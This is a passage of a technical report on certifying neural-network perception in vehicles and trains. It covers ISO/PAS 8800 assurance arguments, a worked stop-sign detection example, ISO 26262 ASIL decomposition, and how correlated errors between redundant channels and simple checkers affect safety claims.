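Developers' obligations then depend on the cause of the error. For random hardware failures and "classic systematic faults," such as a bug in the code that runs the network, they must meet ISO 26262 itself. For other malfunctions of the AI system, ISO tailors clauses from the system, software and supporting-process parts of that standard. Wrong answers caused by functional insufficiencies fall under an extended version of the approach in ISO 21448. In Annex C of the specification, ISO analyzes the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning and tailors Part 6, but it labels the annex informative, meaning it is guidance, not a requirement.

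The specification has no equivalent of the graded method tables for a network's performance. ISO writes that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because applications differ so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to its evidence.

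Joyce and colleagues, from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, consider this a strength, because the specification does more than add AI to a conventional approach. Developers can use evidence that suits the network and the task, but they can't establish the claim just by following a list of methods. An assessor has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and two assessors may disagree, as Khastgir's practitioners did over hazard ratings.

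### From missed stop signs to a test score

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, works through such an argument for a network that detects stop signs. He wrote the example for the British standards body BSI. It covers only functional insufficiencies, and he assumes that others have dealt with faults in the hardware and software that run the network.

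The derivation starts with the number of stop signs the vehicle is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs it is likely to pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many images of each sign as the vehicle approaches, so the designers decide how many images the network must detect the sign in before the vehicle acts. They also work out how early the vehicle must act to stop without excessive braking. The resulting requirement is that the network detect the sign in 95 percent of images taken within 80 meters of it.

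Hawkins does not give the number of misses allowed, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose the vehicle passes 500 signs every 1,000 miles and may miss one of them, or 0.2 percent. Suppose also that it stops if the network finds the sign in at least seven of ten images. If the network has an independent 95 percent chance of finding the sign in each image, the vehicle misses about 0.1 percent of signs, which meets the target. If stopping required eight detections, the vehicle would miss 1.2 percent and fail to meet the target.

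The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a branch that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects 19 out of every 20 signs in all of their images and misses the twentieth in all of its images. It still succeeds in 95 percent of images, but the vehicle misses 25 of the 500 signs instead of about one every 2,000 miles. Testers therefore need to count the signs missed over a complete approach as well as the individual images in which the network misses a sign.

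A second requirement limits false detections, which could cause phantom braking. Its wording is unclear, but it appears to allow a false detection in at most 1 percent of images without a relevant stop sign. At ten images a second, that could mean 360 false detections an hour. The rest of the system would have to filter out nearly all of them, for example by comparing them with a map. A third requirement is for the network to place each sign within 1.2 meters of its true position.

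Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which reflects how many signs the network finds, how accurately it locates them and how many of its reports are correct. The score must be at least 0.90 out of 1. Because a high value on one measure can offset a low value on another, the developers must also justify the claim that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. The example explains what this justification would involve but gives no calculation.

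The evidence comes from about 52,000 images of German roads, although the vehicle is meant for the UK. The developers remove signs that do not exist in the UK and add artificial rain, fog and glare where they have too few real examples. People who did not develop the network prepare the final test images. The chosen model keeps a score of 0.90 up to the middle of the scale for artificial haze. Hawkins notes that such a result might lead the developers to restrict the vehicle to driving in no more than a certain level of fog.

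The example shows how developers can turn a limit on harm into a testable requirement, and how much that requirement depends on the assumptions used to derive it. No ASIL appears in the derivation. Hawkins attributes the number of tolerated misses to an analysis in line with ISO 26262, but an ASIL does not specify such a number. An acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 would be a more natural source.

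### The third edition

The next edition of ISO 26262 may address some of the gaps in Part 6. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a post by the safety company's software team, reported plans to align existing requirements and the use of Part 6 with machine learning, and to extend an annex on configuration. The January post predates the drafting of the new software part, which began on October 21, 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The entry lists the document as a working draft.

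The parts have advanced at different speeds. The hardware part has reached a ballot. Comments on the second working drafts of the vocabulary and of Part 9, which covers ASIL decomposition, closed only on March 3, 2026. UL expected publication no earlier than 2027, and ISO's page for Part 7 lists no publication date. Any delay in the slower parts could push the complete edition from late 2027, Ward's estimate, into 2028.

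The new edition is unlikely to make an ASIL a measure of how well a network recognizes pedestrians. The scope statement in ISO's entry for the new Part 9 excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, as the current edition does.

ISO is developing the rules for AI performance separately. It plans to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full International Standards and registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on October 7, 2026. The first part will define terms and concepts, the second will set general requirements for all types of AI, and later parts will set detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. A technical report with further worked examples has been in preparation since June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

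## Can an integrity level be split between a neural network and another element?

If developers cannot show that a network's outputs meet ASIL D, they can try ASIL decomposition, which replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assigns them to separate elements, usually at lower levels. A network developed to ASIL B, or with no ASIL, could then serve in a function rated ASIL D. Whether this is legitimate depends on the second element and on how often it fails in the same situations as the network.

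### The permitted splits

Part 9 of ISO 26262 lists the combinations that designers may use:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the original requirement. Developers build a B(D) element with the methods for ASIL B, but they integrate and test the combined elements at ASIL D. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, every split adds up to the original level. As with the hazard classes, adding levels loosely resembles multiplying probabilities, and multiplying them is valid only if the elements fail independently.

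The standard therefore allows a split only if each element satisfies the original requirement by itself, so that the vehicle stays safe if the other one fails. The elements must also be sufficiently independent, which developers establish through a dependent failure analysis. They look for single causes that could disable both elements, such as a shared power supply, and for failures that spread, as when one program overwrites another's memory. Splitting the level does not relax the hardware targets, so two control units that share an ASIL D safety goal as B(D) + B(D) must together still meet the ASIL D limit of 10<sup>-8</sup> failures per hour.

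In the emergency braking example, the requirement not to brake for absent objects was ASIL C. Developers could assign B(C) to a camera channel and A(C) to a radar channel, and let the car brake hard only if both report an object. Either channel can then prevent phantom braking on its own. But either can block a necessary stop, so the car misses more real objects. If the car instead brakes whenever either channel reports an object, the redundancy protects against misses but makes phantom braking more likely.

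### Two learned channels

Suppose that the car brakes if either channel reports an object, and that each channel relies on its own neural network and misses 1 object in 1,000. The car fails to brake only if both miss the same object. The probability of that is

P(both miss) = p<sup>2</sup> + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that one channel misses an object, and ρ is the correlation between the two channels' errors. The correlation is 0 if the channels err independently and 1 if they always miss the same objects.

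| Correlation | Objects that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.25 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 1,700 |

Even a weak correlation between the two channels' misses removes most of the benefit of the second channel. At a correlation of 0.1, the second channel misses about one in ten of the objects that the first misses, instead of the one in 1,000 it would miss if the two were independent.

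*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured such correlations for pairs of small networks that recognized handwritten letters or sorted tiny photographs into ten classes. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using a different architecture made almost no difference.

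They also penalized pairs of networks during training for making errors together. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on letters to around 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A heavy penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the networks fell from 91 percent to about 72 percent. Giving the networks different views of the object helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the mean correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty.

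These are toy tasks, and the networks made far more errors than a road perception system should. A radar also differs from a camera much more than one viewing angle differs from another. But the results show that separate training alone does not make two networks independent. Schildbach similarly argues that versions of ordinary software written by independent teams are likely to contain the same errors.

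Developers could measure the correlation between their own two channels, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes as much data as testing the pair directly. To show that one channel misses no more than 1 object in 1,000, testers need fewer than 4,000 objects if the channel misses none. To infer a miss rate of 1 in a million for the pair, they must also show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001, which takes 3 to 4 million objects.

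The alternative, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, is to include the dependence in the statistical model. BMW did this for its Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with simplified examples. The car brakes if at least two of its three channels (camera, lidar and radar) detect an obstacle, so one faulty channel cannot cause a phantom stop or prevent a necessary one.

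In the first example, the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, respectively. Allowing for the small sample and assuming the channels fail independently, Werling and colleagues estimate that the combined system misses about 11 pedestrians in a million. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

Werling and colleagues then drop the assumption of independence. Radar and lidar software can both have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car. They therefore estimate each channel's performance separately for each type of scenario, and model influences that the channels share, such as the car's speed. They also train the channels on independent datasets. They write that using different sensor principles can reduce shared influences on performance but not entirely eliminate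 them.

Despite this redundancy, they do not lower the ASIL of the channels. In one scenario, the requirement to avoid a stopped vehicle that juts into the lane is ASIL B, and each of the three channels keeps ASIL B. They reason that the ASIL can be lowered only if each element satisfies the original requirement by itself, and a channel that sometimes misses a vehicle does not.

ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, so a company could read that condition more leniently and argue that a channel satisfies the requirement by reacting correctly to every object it detects. But if a bug disables the camera channel, the car is safe only if the other channels detect the obstacle at that moment, so the protection depends on how software faults and missed objects combine. Werling and colleagues think a numerical analysis of this interaction could show whether a split is justified, but the industry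 would first have to agree on the assumptions, perhaps in a revised standard.

A railway study is more optimistic. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, designed obstacle detection for driverless freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h. Each module has two channels with separate cameras, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and it reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, the module misses 0.04<sup>2</sup>, or 0.16 percent. Three modules work in parallel, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or degraded camera data occurs twice a day, so the rate of dangerous misses is

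(2 / 24) × 0.0016<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour

This is far below the SIL 3 limit of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour, but the calculation treats all six channels as independent. If the three modules always missed the same obstacles, the rate would be 1.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, more than a thousand times the limit. The design stays within the limit only if the second and third modules both miss at most about one in 1,300 of the obstacles that the first one misses.

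Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether the two channels inside a module are independent. They would identify the pixels each channel used for its answer and check statistically whether the two sets are related. They report no results, and the test may not be sufficient, since two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object at night. For the three modules, they assume that different training and different image-recognition software provide independence.

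The design also suits trains better than cars, because a train can brake whenever the modules disagree, while a car that did this on a highway would cause the phantom braking discussed earlier. Even for trains, the standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues would therefore certify the system under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) consider certification feasible for driverless freight and metro trains but not for high-speed passenger trains.

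Some researchers describe the channels in their designs as independent, although the channels merge early. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich propose a separate encoder for each type of sensor. An encoder is a network that condenses raw data into a set of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, combines these numbers into one shared representation, and further networks turn that into object positions or driving commands. If a sensor fails, the encoders for the other sensors keep supplying data, which the researchers compare to redundancy under ASIL decomposition.

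But no encoder can satisfy a safety requirement by itself, because none can produce an object position or a command without the shared stage. An error in that stage affects every output. The implementation Kirchner and colleagues describe even combines the lidar data with the camera images before a single vision transformer processes both. They present a concept without experiments and leave verifying independence to future work. The design might help a car cope with a dirty camera, but it gives no basis for lowering an ASIL.

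### A learned planner and a simpler checker

Designers can also let a neural network plan the path and have simpler software reject dangerous plans. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of its authors, whose Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable backup. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, 2016) recommends a similar pairing for self-driving cars, to separate the most complex functions from simpler safety functions.

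In ISO 26262 notation, the planner could be QM(D) and the checker D(D). The checker then carries the whole requirement. It must be able to prevent the harm alone, so its sensing, its computing and its access to the brakes all have to meet ASIL D.

Splitting an integrity level is easiest when the checker does not need to perceive the road. Werling and colleagues give the example of a Level 2 lane-keeping system, whose steering cap is rated ASIL D but needs no complex perception. The driver handles any drift within the cap, so that failure is usually rated QM. Without an attentive driver, a checker has to detect what is on the road.

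If the checker gets its information about surrounding objects from the planner's perception, it can still catch some errors, such as a path that passes too close to a cyclist the network has detected. But if the network misses the cyclist, both planner and checker treat the lane as empty. Their misses are perfectly correlated, so the pair misses exactly as many objects as the network alone.

Bansal and colleagues avoid this blind spot with a separate lidar detector that uses a conventional algorithm. They can guarantee that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

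y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for the guarantee to hold. This determines the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. A person lying on the road is so low that the guarantee would begin only at short range, and the car would have to drive slowly to be sure of stopping.

In the earlier design, the checker could only order a full stop, which made the car overly cautious. In the new version, the checker first sends the safety limits back to the learned planner, which computes another path. If that path also fails the check, the checker takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe if the check is correct, a safe action is available and the detector operates within its stated limits. Developers would still have to show that these conditions hold in traffic.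 A full stop may not be safe, for example, when a truck is close behind on a wet road.

They also let the checker use the lane markings that the network detects, which safety standards normally prohibit. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent if neither uses the other's output, even when both use the same sensor data. A dependent failure analysis would also have to cover whether glare or fog could cause errors in both.

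BMW's production system has a similar structure. A comfort channel that combines all the sensors normally drives the car. If the car violates safety limits computed from at least two of the individual sensors, the system switches to a fallback path. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles Primary/Guardian/Fallback, an architecture that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2024. In their simplified example, the three sensor channels carry all the safety-critical load and the comfort channel carries none. The checker is partly learned, because the sensor channels also use neural networks.

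### Where no simple checker exists

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that developers can often show that a system is safe without showing that its AI is. Their examples are nuclear plants, where a separate system shuts down the reactor, and railways, where signals switch to stop when certain failures occur. With such a safety layer, errors by the AI controller cause unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents. Developers could even let the controller keep learning in operation.

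If there is no separate safety layer, developers would keep the existing control software as a backup. They would then have to show that a monitor hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, that the backup can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the backup.

Winther and Fredriksen's examples from driving are less convincing. They suggest that a lane assistant could follow a cable buried in the road, and that collision avoidance could use lidar or radar with simple rules. Carmakers cannot count on roads having such cables. Lidar or radar with simple rules can detect that something is ahead, but not that a traffic light is red or that a child on the curb is about to run into the road. A checker for these cases would need to recognize and predict, which are the tasks developers use neural networks for. Winther and Fredriksen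 concede that AI may be the only realistic option in autonomous driving, and that developers are then "stuck" if they cannot provide the necessary assurance for it.

The developers could therefore assign a lidar checker the requirement not to hit a large obstacle, even at ASIL D, and rate the learned planner QM for that requirement. They have no comparable checker for the red light, so the network that recognizes it keeps the level of the original requirement unless they can justify another split.

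The comparison with reactors and railways also assumes that shutting down is safe. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes the same, because it was written mainly for functions that can switch off after a fault. An automated vehicle at highway speed has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop, so its backup must also perceive the road and steer.
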